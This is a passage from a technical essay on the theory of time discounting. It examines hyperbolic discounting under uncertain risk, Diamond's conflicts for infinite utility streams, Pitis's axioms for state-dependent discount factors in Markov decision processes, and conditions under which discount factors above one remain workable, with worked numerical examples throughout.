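The discount rate falls with delay because an agent that survives for a long time is probably one that faces the lower risk. In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that a particular spread of possible risks produces hyperbolic weights exactly, a result that *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* presents in continuous time. If the risk per unit of time is λ, the chance of surviving until t is e^(−λt). Let λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that small risks are more likely than large ones. The average chance of survival is then

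∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt),

where the integral runs over all values of λ from zero up.

With k = 1, these are the weights of the hyperbolic agent that planned to wait for 110 pounds on day 31 but took 100 on day 30. Suppose the agent discounts because the payer might default, and its average estimate of that risk is initially 1 per day. If day 30 comes without a default, the risk is probably small, and by Bayes' rule the agent's average estimate falls to 1/31 per day. A payment one day later now has a weight of 31/32, so the 110 pounds is worth about 106.6, and the agent waits as planned.

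The same holds for any pattern of risk. Let S(t) be the chance, as estimated today, of surviving until date t. If the agent survives until date k, its chance of surviving until a later date t becomes S(t)/S(k). Surviving multiplies all the remaining weights by the same number, 1/S(k), which is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. The agent's preferences are neither stationary nor time-invariant, but it keeps its plans. An agent that still used 1/(1 + t) on day 30, with t counted from that day, would be making a mistake about probability rather than about the value of time, because it would be ignoring thirty days of evidence.

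Callender argues that where mortality is high and food and shelter are uncertain, steep hyperbolic discounting may be the best policy, and that calling it a character defect would be a mistake. He makes a similar point about the well-known experiments in which a child can have a small treat now or a larger one when the experimenter returns. The children don't know when that will be, and McGuire and Kable have argued that it is often rational to stop waiting under such uncertainty.

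None of this supports pure time preference, and the discount for risk applies only to outcomes that would be lost if the feared event happened. Someone who cares how their children fare after their own death has no reason to discount the children's welfare by their own chance of survival.

### Diamond's argument from endless streams

Another argument for impatience starts from the difficulty of treating all dates equally when there is no last date, rather than from risk. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, explored how much impatience various axioms imply. His best-known result is that three attractive conditions conflict. The first is equal treatment, which requires that swapping the utilities of two dates leave a stream equally good. The second is that a stream that is better at every date is better overall. The third is continuity.

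Suppose each period's utility is between 0 and 1, and take the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …). By swapping dates, we can move a thousand 1s to the front, or a million, and equal treatment of dates makes each resulting stream exactly as good as the original. If two streams count as close when they agree for long enough at the beginning, these streams approach (1, 1, 1, …) as we move more 1s to the front. Continuity then makes (1, 1, 1, …) exactly as good as the original. We can move the 0s to the front in the same way, so (0, 0, 0, …) must also be as good as the original. The two constant streams are therefore equally good, although the first is better at every date.

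This way of measuring closeness already neglects the distant future, so a neutralist can reject it. But Diamond also used Koopmans's measure, the largest gap in any one period, and a conflict remains if we require that a stream be better whenever it is better at one date and no worse at any other. Suppose a stream begins with 0 and its later periods include every fraction between 0 and 1, as well as 1 itself. Raising the first period from 0 to 1 must improve it. We could instead rearrange the original stream so that the first period gets the 1, the period that had 1 gets 0.99, the period that had 0.99 gets 0.98, and so on down to the period that had 0.01, which gets 0. For a neutralist, the rearranged stream is as good as the original, but it is within 0.01 of the improved stream in every period. Smaller steps bring it as close as we like, so continuity makes the improved stream no better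 than the original.

The example also shows why a neutral agent need not accept continuity. The rearranged stream is worse than the improved one by 0.01 in each of a hundred periods, a total loss of 1. With steps of 0.0001, the loss is spread over ten thousand periods, but the total is still 1. Continuity requires the loss to become negligible as it is spread more thinly, but an agent that cares equally about every period has no reason to treat it that way. An exponential discounter does satisfy continuity, because its weights add up to a finite total, 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, losing 0.0001 in every period forever lowers its total value by only 0.01. If all periods had the same positive weight, the weights would add up to infinity, and so would the same loss repeated forever.

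Later work shows that changing the definition of continuity doesn't always remove the conflict. Shinotsuka, in *Equity, continuity, and myopia*, defines continuity by the Mackey topology, another notion of closeness that gives little importance to sufficiently distant periods. He finds that the only preference that treats dates equally and is continuous in this sense is the trivial one, which never ranks one stream above another. Anyone who wants to treat dates equally and still rank some streams above others therefore needs a ranking that isn't continuous in these ways.

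### The overtaking criterion

The best-known candidate is the overtaking criterion, which ranks one stream above another if its running total is always higher from some date on. For example, (0, 2, 2, 0, 0, …) is better than (3, 0, 0, 0, …), because its total is 4 against 3 from the third period onwards. Swapping the outcomes at two dates affects the running total only until the later date, so the criterion treats dates equally. A stream that is better at every date has a higher total throughout, so it ranks higher. Putting the same outcome in front of two streams adds the same amount to both totals, so the ranking is also stationary.

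The criterion leaves some streams unranked. The running totals of (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, …, while those of (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) are 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, …. The lead changes in every period, so neither stream stays ahead. An agent with γ = 0.99 prefers the stream that begins with 1, though only by about 0.005. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, reports that no ranking one can explicitly construct is complete, treats dates equally and is sensitive to improvements. A neutral agent therefore has to leave some pairs unranked or rely on a ranking that no one can write down.

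Gaps of this kind seem a minor problem. They never arise between two streams that are identical after some date, because the running totals differ by a fixed amount from then on. A more serious problem is that a neutral agent may have no best plan. The agent with γ = 1 that could collect t/(t + 1) at step t always did better by waiting one more step. Koopmans called a similar problem the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", and it is Greene's only reservation about neutrality. He is willing to allow a very slight bias towards the near for beings who live for ever. With γ = 0.999, the agent would stop at step 31 and collect 31/32. But a slight bias solves this problem only if the gains from waiting shrink. If the reward grew by 5 per cent at every step, even an agent with γ = 0.99 would wait for ever, because 1.05 × 0.99 is above one.

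Continuity is useful to a modeller because it helps guarantee that a ranking has a utility function and that a best plan exists, but it provides only limited support for impatience. Over any fixed number of periods, an undiscounted sum is continuous, treats all dates equally and rises with every improvement, so Diamond's conflict gives a person with a finite life no reason to discount within it. For endless streams, continuity and sensitivity to improvements together rule out equal treatment of all dates, but they don't require the weights to fall quickly or at a constant rate. A discount factor of 0.999999 per year satisfies both conditions and leaves an outcome a century away with 99.99 per cent of its weight.

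## What follows if an agent ranks policies instead of trajectories?

The proofs so far start from rankings of streams, or of lotteries over streams. But an agent can only choose a policy, and the trajectory that results depends on chance. Pitis therefore started from rational rankings of policies and derived a formula much like Epstein's, in which the discount factor can differ between states and actions.

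### What a finished trajectory leaves out

Suppose a courier can take the road, which is worth 8, or cross a frozen lake. The ice holds nine times in ten, and the courier then arrives early, which is worth 10. When the ice cracks, a reckless courier keeps going and falls through, which is worth −200, while a cautious one turns back, which is worth 0. The expected value of crossing is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 for the reckless courier and 9 for the cautious one. So only the cautious courier should cross, even though both follow the same trajectory when the ice holds.

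Pitis does not rank trajectories because judging one in which the agent took a risk and avoided harm requires an assumption about what the agent would otherwise have done. It is also unclear whether to judge the quality of the actions or only the outcome. Ranking policies alone doesn't work either, because "turn left at the fork" may be the best rule from one village and the worst from another. Pitis therefore ranks prospects, which pair a starting state with a policy, before any of the uncertainty is resolved.

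The objection has less force against lotteries over trajectories, which Epstein used, because a lottery does show the risk. Once Pitis's axioms hold, each trajectory can also be valued at the sum of its discounted rewards, as Pitis (2023) notes in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. The safe crossing has the same value for both couriers, and their values differ only on the branch in which the ice cracks. The more important difference is that an agent that ranks prospects need not rank trajectories that no policy can produce. Pitis uses this point to resist Meyer and Epstein's upper limit on the discount factor.

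### The seven axioms

Pitis first assumes that the ranking of prospects does not depend on the date or on what happened before the starting state. This assumption, called Markov preference, includes time invariance. The axioms then apply to prospects and to lotteries over them.

The first four axioms are the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions: asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity. Asymmetry means that an agent that prefers p to q does not also prefer q to p. Negative transitivity means that if it does not prefer p to q, and does not prefer q to r, it does not prefer p to r. Together, these two conditions are equivalent to completeness and transitivity. The other three axioms concern planning.

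5. *Irrelevance of unrealizable actions.* Two policies are equally good in a state if they produce the same process from there.
6. *Dynamic consistency.* Take two plans that begin with the same action. The agent ranks them now as it will rank what remains of them after taking that action, before it learns where the action has led.
7. *Horizon continuity.* Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as following the first for ever, as n grows.

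The fifth axiom rules out preferences about what the agent would do in a state it will never reach. Bowling and colleagues discuss a case where the only acceptable policy makes a particular choice in a second state, even though the policy's choice in the first state means the agent never gets there.

Pitis's result depends mostly on dynamic consistency, his version of the requirement that an agent keep to its plans. Together with Markov preference, it plays the role that stationarity played for Koopmans.

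Horizon continuity is a form of impatience, and an agent that cares equally about all dates can violate it. The earlier agent with γ = 1, which can collect t/(t + 1) at step t, is an example. The value of waiting n steps and then collecting approaches 1 as n grows, but waiting for ever is worth nothing. Such an agent has no obvious reason to accept an axiom that rules out these preferences.

The axiom does simplify planning, because if there is a best policy, there is one that chooses each action from the current state alone. Suppose a policy is the best one from every state. The agent could follow its rule for the first step and then restart the policy at the next state. Restarting is at least as good as continuing, since the policy is the best from any state. By dynamic consistency, following the first-step rule and then restarting is therefore at least as good as the original policy. The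 agent can restart again at every later step, so by horizon continuity, using the first-step rule for ever is also at least as good.

### From consistency to a variable factor

Pitis's third theorem gives the form that utility must take. For a fixed state s and action a, let aΠ be the plan that takes a in s and then follows the policy Π. An agent can rank such plans by U(s, aΠ), the utility of the whole plan, or by E[U(s′, Π)], the expected utility of Π from the next state s′. Dynamic consistency makes the two rankings agree.

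They agree on mixtures of plans too. A policy may flip a coin to choose between Π and Ω, and this produces the same process as a lottery between them. As in Epstein's proof, the two utilities can then differ only by a positive affine change, so there are numbers R(s,a) and Γ(s,a), with Γ(s,a) above zero, such that

U(s, aΠ) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) × E[U(s′, Π)].

The same two numbers apply whatever policy follows. But we fixed s and a at the start, so the proof doesn't show that the numbers are the same for other states or actions. The proof also doesn't use the seventh axiom, horizon continuity, so an agent that rejects it still has a utility of this form.

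The discount factor can vary even when an agent ranks lotteries over trajectories instead of policies. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) derive the same kind of formula from lotteries over finite trajectories. They add one axiom to the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, memorylessness, under which adding the same past to the start of two lotteries does not change how the agent ranks them. Each transition then has a reward and a positive multiplier for whatever follows. The two approaches differ on what an agent should be able to rank, but neither leads to a constant factor.

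### Three paths along a cliff

Pitis shows with an example that the axioms allow preferences that no constant discount factor can represent. An agent walks forever along a cliff, on a high, middle or low path. At each step it can drop one level, but it can't climb back up. The second column of the table gives the utilities Pitis assigns to seven plans, and the third gives their values in a model with γ = 0.9.

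| Plan | Assigned utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| High path for ever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 | −20 |
| Low path for ever | 100 | 100 |
| From high, drop to middle and then to low at once | 70 | 70 |
| The same, after one step on the high path | 60 | 60 |
| From middle, drop to low at once | 80 | 80 |
| The same, after one step on the middle path | 70 | 70 |

The model's rewards come from the last five rows. Dropping from the middle path immediately is worth 80 and dropping one step later is worth 70, so the reward for a step along the middle path must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Repeating that step forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. For the high path, the same calculation gives a reward of 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 and a value of −30. The model therefore assigns the wrong value to both paths and ranks them in the wrong order.

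Changing the constant discount factor doesn't remove the conflict. For any γ below 1, the reward for a step is 70 − 80γ on the middle path and 60 − 70γ on the high path, a difference of 10 − 10γ. Dividing this by 1 − γ gives the difference in value between walking the two paths forever. The middle path is therefore always worth 10 more, whereas the agent prefers the high path by 50.

The formula with a variable factor recovers every assigned value. Pitis gives one suitable set of numbers.

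| Step | Reward with γ = 0.9 | Pitis's reward R | Pitis's factor Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 10 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Drop from middle to low | −10 | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the middle path | −2 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Drop from high to middle | −2 | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the high path | −3 | 25 | 0.5 |

Staying on the low path forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Dropping from middle to low is worth −10 + 0.9 × 100 = 80, and doing so one step later is worth 0 + 0.875 × 80 = 70. Dropping from high to middle and then to low is worth −2 + 0.9 × 80 = 70, and starting one step later is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. Staying on the middle path forever is worth 0, and staying on the high path forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50.

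The constant-factor model also misranks two plans that the agent could choose between. From the high path, the agent could drop to the middle path and stay there. With γ = 0.9, this plan is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20, so the model ranks it above staying high, which is worth −30. With Pitis's numbers, the plan is worth −2, far below the 50 for staying high. The model still gives the highest value to the best plan, which is to go straight down to the low path.

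One step of delay shrinks the advantage of descending by a different proportion on each path. On the high path, descending immediately is worth 20 more than never descending (70 against 50), while descending one step late is worth only 10 more (60 against 50), so the delay halves the advantage. On the middle path, the delay reduces the advantage from 80 to 70, or to seven-eighths. A constant discount factor would have to equal both 1/2 and 7/8.

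In terms of gambles, the agent on the high path is indifferent between descending one step late and a coin flip between descending at once and never descending. On the middle path, it would accept such a gamble in place of the delay only if the chance of descending at once were at least 7/8. It is hard to find a mistake in either attitude or in having both, and the agent never departs from its plans.

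The seven utilities determine the reward and the factor for staying on the high and middle paths, but not for the other three steps. On the low path, for example, any factor below one works if the reward is 100 × (1 − Γ). To exclude this agent, we have to require that a delay has the same effect everywhere. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* does this with its Fixed Discount Indifference axiom, which posits a single factor for all cases. The axiom states exactly what a constant factor requires, but it gives no independent reason to accept one.

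### Moving the factor into the reward

A defender of the constant factor could reply that the problem lies in how the rewards are defined. If a step's reward can depend on everything that came before it, we can keep γ constant and still reproduce the agent's preferences exactly.

Let R₀, R₁, R₂, … be the rewards along a trajectory and Γ₀, Γ₁, Γ₂, … the factors. Let Pₜ be the product of all the factors before step t, with P₀ = 1. When the sum converges, the trajectory is worth

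P₀R₀ + P₁R₁ + P₂R₂ + …

Now choose any constant γ above zero and define a new reward for each step,

R*ₜ = (Pₜ/γᵗ) × Rₜ.

If we discount the new rewards at the constant factor γ, each term becomes γᵗ × R*ₜ = PₜRₜ, so every trajectory keeps its value and every policy keeps its expected value. Bowling and colleagues use the special case γ = 1, in which a designer gives the agent rewards that are "already discounted". Pitis (2023) tracks a similar ratio, but to combine objectives with different discount factors.

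On the cliff, let γ = 0.9. The ratio Pₜ/γᵗ starts at 1 and falls by a factor of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, with every step along the high path. The new rewards for staying high are 25, 13.9, 7.7 and so on. Discounting them at 0.9 gives 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + …, which adds up to 50 as it should. But the reward for a step along the low path now depends on how many steps the agent first spent on the high path. It is 10 if the agent spent none there, about 5.6 if it spent one, and about 3.1 if it spent two.

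The new rewards can also grow without bound. With γ = 0.5, the ratio on the low path is multiplied by 1.8 at each step, and the reward for the eleventh step is about 3,570. A γ of at least 0.9 prevents this here, because no factor in Pitis's table exceeds 0.9. But if the agent could repeat a step with a factor above one and a nonzero reward, no γ below one would keep the new rewards bounded.

A constant discount factor therefore rules out none of these preferences by itself. It restricts them only if the reward must depend on the present state and action alone. Even then, the restriction depends on what counts as the state. If the state includes the ratio Pₜ/γᵗ, which is one extra number, the new reward meets that requirement. Similarly, letting utilities vary with the calendar date made every consistent agent an exponential discounter.

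A risk of ending works like a discount factor, so one can also move some discount factors into the probabilities, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention. Suppose γ = 0.9 and each step along the high path has a 4/9 chance of ending the walk, with no utility afterwards. Later utility then gets a weight of 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5, as in Pitis's table. This gives the right values, but the model includes a danger that the walker doesn't face. Someone who wants to keep beliefs separate from preferences should therefore keep the variable factor.

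### Preferences that ignore history

Markov preference is a strong assumption for an agent whose tastes depend on its past. Pitis suggests that one could consider only choices made at the very beginning, or treat the assumption as a limit on the design of artificial agents, many of which choose based only on their current input. The most general defence is to include the relevant past in the state, much as Meyer did with his state descriptor. Two histories then count as the same internal state if they end in the same external state and lead to the same ranking of policies.

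Pitis notes that this may require uncountably many internal states even if the environment has only a few states. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) works out how much memory is needed when the number of periods is finite. He merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, are equally good whenever the same plan follows, and remain equivalent after any common next step. Under his axioms, this gives the smallest addition to the physical state that still lets one compute utility recursively.

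A simple wish for variety shows why memory matters. Suppose an agent alternates for ever between two rooms and has tea or coffee in each. It wants a different drink in each room and doesn't mind which goes where. With a constant factor, and rewards that depend only on the room and the drink, having x in the first room and y in the second is worth

[r₁(x) + γr₂(y)]/(1 − γ²).

The values of the two mixed plans, tea then coffee and coffee then tea, have the same sum as the values of the two uniform plans, so the mixed plans can't both be better than both uniform ones. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* traces a counterexample of this form to *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) and shows that it also violates the condition that would allow a variable discount factor.

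Letting the factor vary therefore doesn't help this agent, but remembering its last drink does. It can then receive a reward of 1 whenever the new drink differs from the last one, with a constant γ. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly finds that reward machines, which keep a limited memory of past events, can produce some orderings of policies that rewards based only on state and action can't. Wanting variety is not a mistake, so Markov preference is reasonable only if the state includes whatever the agent cares about.

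### Choosing where to start

Pitis's first four axioms also cover lotteries between prospects that begin in different states, such as a coin flip between starting on the high path and starting on the low one. An agent never faces such a choice, because it is always in one particular state. Pitis asks us to imagine the agent choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", as Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. An agent's designer comes closer to facing this choice, because the designer can set the agent's internal state.

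Suppose we double every utility on the middle path and leave the others alone. The agent still makes the same choices among plans from any given starting point. But the factor for dropping from high to middle falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the factor for dropping from middle to low rises from 0.9 to 1.8. So the size of either factor is meaningful only if we can compare utilities across the two states.

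The factors for staying on a path don't change, because the scale is the same before and after the step. The factor is still 1/2 on the high path and 7/8 on the middle path. The cliff example therefore works even for someone who rejects the hypothetical choice.

Chance also makes some comparisons between states matter to the agent's choices. If a gust of wind may leave the agent on either the high or the middle path, the agent may have to choose which path to prepare a better plan for. Its choice shows how much a unit of utility on one path counts against a unit on the other, but not which path is better to be on.

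The hypothetical choice matters more when we move the factor into the reward. In the version with γ = 0.9, an agent that has already spent one step on the high path values staying there forever at about 27.8, down from 50. The values of all its other plans have shrunk in the same proportion, so its decisions don't change. But behind the veil, it would rather start on the high path afresh than start with one step already taken, while Markov preference requires it to be indifferent. Someone who finds such comparisons meaningless can choose between the two descriptions only for convenience.

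### Coin flips that the agent makes itself

The proof of the formula treats an agent's own random choices like lotteries in the world. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, separates the two because an agent may value being able to choose. In this model, an agent that picks at random between two actions worth 10 each values the situation at 10 + (ln 2)/β, where β measures how strongly it favours better actions. With β = 1 this is about 10.7, but independence would require 10. Pitis therefore applies independence only to lotteries over deterministic plans, where chance picks the plan before the agent starts, and states that the earlier proof then applies unchanged.

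The proof then needs dynamic consistency to cover those lotteries too, but the 2026 version of the axiom compares only deterministic plans with each other. Suppose the agent that dislikes large jumps is in a world without chance, where it picks a whole number from 0 to 20 at each step. It ranks any two deterministic plans with the same first number in the same order as their remainders, so it satisfies the axiom as stated. It can also rank lotteries over plans by expected utility. But its utility today is not an affine function of its utility from the next step on, because it gives little weight to the part of a gap beyond ten units.

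The difference appears only in choices between lotteries, because this agent's attitude to future risks depends on what it has today. Epstein's risk independence rules out such an agent, and so does dynamic consistency when extended to lotteries over plans. Anyone who finds the agent's attitude reasonable should therefore reject even the variable discount factor as a requirement of rationality.

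## When can a discount factor exceed one?

In the formula that Pitis derived from rankings of policies, each factor Γ(s,a) must be positive but has no upper limit. Meyer and Epstein derived nearly the same formula and concluded that no factor can exceed one. Their repetition proof assumes that utility is bounded over all streams and that the agent ranks streams in which any outcome repeats any number of times. If either assumption is false, a factor above one is possible.

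When the discount factor exceeds one, an agent cares more about the difference between two futures if that difference is delayed. This need not reflect an odd attitude to time. Feinberg and Huang (2015), in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*, mention models from population genetics and marketing in which one individual can have several successors. They show that such growth is mathematically the same as a discount factor above one. Suppose a planner adds up everyone's well-being and the population grows by 2 per cent a period. A gain for each person next period then counts 1.02 times as much as the same gain for each person now, even though the planner doesn't care about dates.

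### Sequences that cannot happen

Pitis replies to Meyer and Epstein that an agent need not rank impossible sequences, even hypothetically. For example, a chess player has no reason to evaluate an endless series of e4 moves, because no game allows a player to keep moving pawns to the square e4 forever.

Suppose an agent alternates for ever between a study and a garden and gets a reward of 1 at each step. Its factor is 1.2 in the study and 0.7 in the garden, so

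U(study) = 1 + 1.2 × U(garden) and U(garden) = 1 + 0.7 × U(study).

The solution is 13.75 for the study and about 10.6 for the garden. The agent can't spend two steps in a row in the study, so it can repeat the step with the factor of 1.2 only as part of a round trip, which multiplies later utility by 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. Utility therefore stays bounded along every possible trajectory, even though one factor is above one.

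### The walker who slips

Another of Pitis's examples drops the premise of bounded utility. It changes the cliff example by making the high path slippery. An agent that tries to stay on the high path still gets a reward of 25, but its factor is now 1.2, and half the time it slips down to the middle path. From there it drops straight to the low path, a plan worth 80. The utility U of trying to stay up satisfies

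U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × U + 0.5 × 80) = 73 + 0.6U,

so U = 182.5.

Here the agent can repeat the step many times if it is lucky. A walk in which the agent slips on the nth attempt is worth 205 × 1.2ⁿ − 125. This is 121 if it slips on the first attempt, about 1,144 on the tenth and nearly 1.9 million on the fiftieth. These values have no upper limit, and the rewards for staying up forever add up to infinity. But the chance of slipping on the nth attempt is 1 in 2ⁿ, and this chance shrinks faster than the values grow. Every prospect in the example has a utility between −2 and 182.5.

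Pitis also proves a general limit on such examples. If two plans follow the same rule for n steps and then only one switches to a different policy, the difference between their utilities today is the difference that remains after n steps, weighted by the discount factors and probabilities along the way. Horizon continuity, the last of the seven axioms, requires today's difference to vanish as n grows. So if there are finitely many states and the available policies are varied enough, the expected product of the discount factors must shrink to zero under every fixed rule. For the walker who stays on the high path, the weight on what follows is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 at each attempt.

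### The case for the two premises

The walker's utility is finite only because the path is slippery enough. With a slip chance of 20 per cent, trying to stay up is worth 1,105. With 17 per cent it is worth 10,330, and at one in six or less it is infinite. An agent that learned the path was safer than it had thought could therefore be left without usable preferences. We expect a rational agent's values to survive a change in its beliefs. This is a good argument for a full domain, meaning that the agent should be able to rank every lottery over trajectories, whatever the probabilities.

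Unbounded utility also lets unlikely outcomes dominate a decision. If the walker has a 20 per cent chance of slipping on each attempt, the chance of making more than twenty attempts without slipping is about 1 per cent, but those walks account for nearly half of the plan's value.

A defender of the full domain can add that Pitis also relies on hypothetical choices, since the axioms require the agent to rank lotteries between starting states. But each of those states could occur, whereas the endless e4 game violates the rules that define the moves. The range of options an agent should be able to rank therefore depends on what the options are. Epstein's streams are amounts of consumption, and someone could consume the same amount every day. But each step in an MDP includes the state in which the agent acts, and many steps cannot happen twice in a row.

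Boundedness is harder to defend as a requirement of rationality, because it is not neutral about time. Someone who thinks that each further happy year adds the same amount to the value of an endless life rejects boundedness. An agent near the top of a bounded utility scale would also turn down almost any improvement to avoid a small risk of disaster.

A better argument against a factor above one applies when the agent can repeat the step at will. Suppose each step of waiting gives an agent a reward of 1 with a factor of 1.1, and the agent can leave at any time for a prospect worth 5. Leaving after one step is worth 1 + 1.1 × 5 = 6.5, and leaving after ten steps is worth about 29. Each further delay adds more than the last, so there is no best time to leave. Yet the formula values waiting for ever at −10, which is worse than leaving at once. This violates horizon continuity. The argument does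 not assume bounded utility, but it does not apply to the slipping walker, because chance ends the walk.

### Eventual discounting

Stachurski and Zhang (2020), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, replace the requirement that every factor be below one with a weaker condition called eventual discounting. In their model, the factor depends on a randomly changing state that the agent can't influence. Eventual discounting holds if, for some number of steps n, the expected product of the first n factors is below one from every starting state. A constant factor must therefore be below one, but a factor drawn independently each period only has to be below one on average.

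When the state persists, the average is not enough. Suppose an agent has a factor of 1.05 in a patient state and 0.80 in an impatient state, and it stays in its current state with probability p. It spends half its time in each state on average, whatever p is. To test for eventual discounting, make a matrix in which each entry is the factor in one state times the probability of moving from it to another:

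| From | To patient | To impatient |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1.05p | 1.05(1 − p) |
| Impatient | 0.80(1 − p) | 0.80p |

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is its spectral radius, which is the long-run growth rate of the expected product of factors, expressed as a multiple per period. Stachurski and Zhang prove that eventual discounting holds exactly when the spectral radius is below one. Here it is the larger solution λ of

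λ² − 1.85pλ + 0.84(2p − 1) = 0.

The next table shows the result for three values of p, with the value of receiving 1 in every period for ever.

| Chance of staying in the same state | Average stay | Spectral radius | Value from the patient state | Value from the impatient state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 periods | 0.925 | 15 | 11.7 |
| 0.90 | 10 periods | 0.978 | 55 | 19.3 |
| 0.98 | 50 periods | 1.030 | infinite | infinite |

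The radius reaches one when p is 16/17, or about 0.94. Persistence matters because factors above one compound during a long stay in the patient state. At p = 0.98, an agent that starts there has about a 1.8 per cent chance of staying for 200 periods. By then, its weight on later rewards would have grown more than 17,000-fold, so these rare cases alone add about 300 to the expected weight. A typical trajectory, however, spends about half its time in each state, so its weights shrink by a factor of about 0.917 per period, the square root of 1.05 × 0.80. Almost every trajectory therefore has a finite total, but the average over all of them is infinite. Someone who accepts the premise of bounded utility would object to these preferences even at p = 0.90, since an unbroken stay in the patient state gives an infinite total.

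### What the condition secures

If rewards are bounded and some technical conditions hold, eventual discounting is enough for the main results of the standard theory. Stachurski and Zhang prove that every policy has a finite value and at least one policy is optimal. The best achievable values are the only bounded, continuous solution to the Bellman equation, and a policy is optimal exactly when its action in each state maximises the right-hand side of that equation. Value iteration, which repeatedly improves an estimate of the values, and policy iteration, which repeatedly improves a policy, both converge to the best values.

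With a constant factor below one, each iteration of the Bellman equation brings any two estimates of the values closer together, but with eventual discounting they may move apart at first. For the agent with p = 0.90, the expected product of factors from the patient state rises to about 1.09 after three periods and first falls below one after ten. *Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* (2021) reaches a similar condition by measuring the gap between two estimates separately in each state. A matrix then bounds how much the gap in one state affects the gaps in others, and the matrix's spectral radius has to be below one.

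Stachurski and Zhang show that, under mild conditions, a spectral radius below one is also necessary for the expected total to be finite if rewards always stay between two positive numbers. It is not necessary for every set of rewards, because an agent whose rewards are zero after some date has a finite total whatever its discount factors are.

The Bellman equation can have a solution even when values are infinite. At p = 0.98, the equation for receiving 1 per period has a solution of about −36 in the patient state and 2 in the impatient state. A sum of positive rewards cannot be negative, so these numbers cannot be the true values. Sargent and Stachurski prove in *Dynamic Programming* (2024) that when all rewards are positive, an equation of this kind has a unique positive solution exactly when the spectral radius is below one.

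### Factors above one in economics

Economists use discount factors above one in models where interest rates can't fall any further. A temporary rise in patience makes households want to save more, which pushes the interest rate down to zero. In their 2011 study of government spending, Christiano, Eichenbaum and Rebelo use a factor of 1.02 that persists with a probability of at most 0.82 per period and then drops permanently below one. Stachurski and Zhang show that the spectral radius is the larger of the later factor and 1.02 times the probability of persistence. Both are below one, since the product is at most about 0.84, so eventual discounting holds.

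A 2019 model by Hills, Nakata and Schmidt comes much closer to the limit. Its discount factor moves between about 0.95 and 1.04, and its spectral radius is 0.9996. Stachurski and Zhang find that greater volatility or persistence in the factor raises the radius, and that each strengthens the effect of the other.

Factors above one also arise when a firm discounts its profits at the market interest rate r, because 1/(1 + r) exceeds one when r is negative. Sargent and Stachurski cite a study of long historical records by Farmer and colleagues, in which the real rate is negative about a third of the time. But an interest rate is a reason to discount money, not well-being. The models of patient households use a factor above one to produce a rise in saving, and don't address whether such patience is reasonable. They show that one can plan with factors above one, so such preferences are workable,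 but they aren't evidence about what rationality requires.

### Changing the scale in each state

As with the doubled utilities on the cliff's middle path, rescaling utility separately in each state changes individual factors but not the agent's choices. If we multiply all utilities in each state s by a positive number k(s), the factor for a step from s to s′ becomes

Γ(s,a) × k(s)/k(s′).

For the agent that alternates between study and garden, dividing all utilities in the study by 1.2 changes the factors from 1.2 and 0.7 to 1 and 0.84. Dividing them by about 1.31 makes both factors 0.917. The product over the round trip is 0.84 in every case. On any route that returns to its starting state, each k(s) appears in the product once in the numerator and once in the denominator for every visit to s, so they all cancel.

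On a route that ends in a different state, all but the first and last of these numbers cancel. With finitely many states, the ratio of those two stays between fixed limits however long the route is, so it can't affect the long-run growth rate, and the spectral radius is the same on every scale. Stachurski and Zhang prove a related result for factors of the form b × Z(t+1)/Z(t), where Z is a random quantity that stays between two positive limits. Eventual discounting then holds exactly when b is below one, however much Z fluctuates.

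If there are finitely many states and no loop has a product of factors above one, we can remove all factors above one in this way. We divide each state's utilities by the largest product of factors along any route that starts there, counting a route of no steps as 1. But if a loop has a product above one, at least one of its factors must be above one on every scale. In the slipping walker example, each step that starts and ends on the high path is itself a loop, so its factor is 1.2 on every scale.

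Feinberg and Huang use a change of scale to turn problems with factors above one into ordinary discounted ones. They take the method from the mathematician Arthur Veinott, who credited it to Alan Hoffman. In the walker's case, we divide utilities on the high path by 1.75. The weight on staying up is still 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, but the weight on slipping falls from 0.6 to about 0.34, so the total is about 0.94. We can then describe the walker as having a factor of 0.94 and a 36 per cent chance of slipping. If we also add an imaginary chance that the walk ends at each of the other steps, we can use 0.94 throughout. The best actions are the same in both descriptions, which is useful for computation. But the chance of slipping in the new description is wrong, so it does not show that the walker really has a factor below one.

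This freedom disappears if the agent can compare prospects across states, because a single scale then covers all states. Epstein's model has no states, so his agent also has only one scale. Any level of consumption can be repeated in the next period, which forms a loop, so rescaling could not bring a factor above one down to one or below.

### When actions affect the factor

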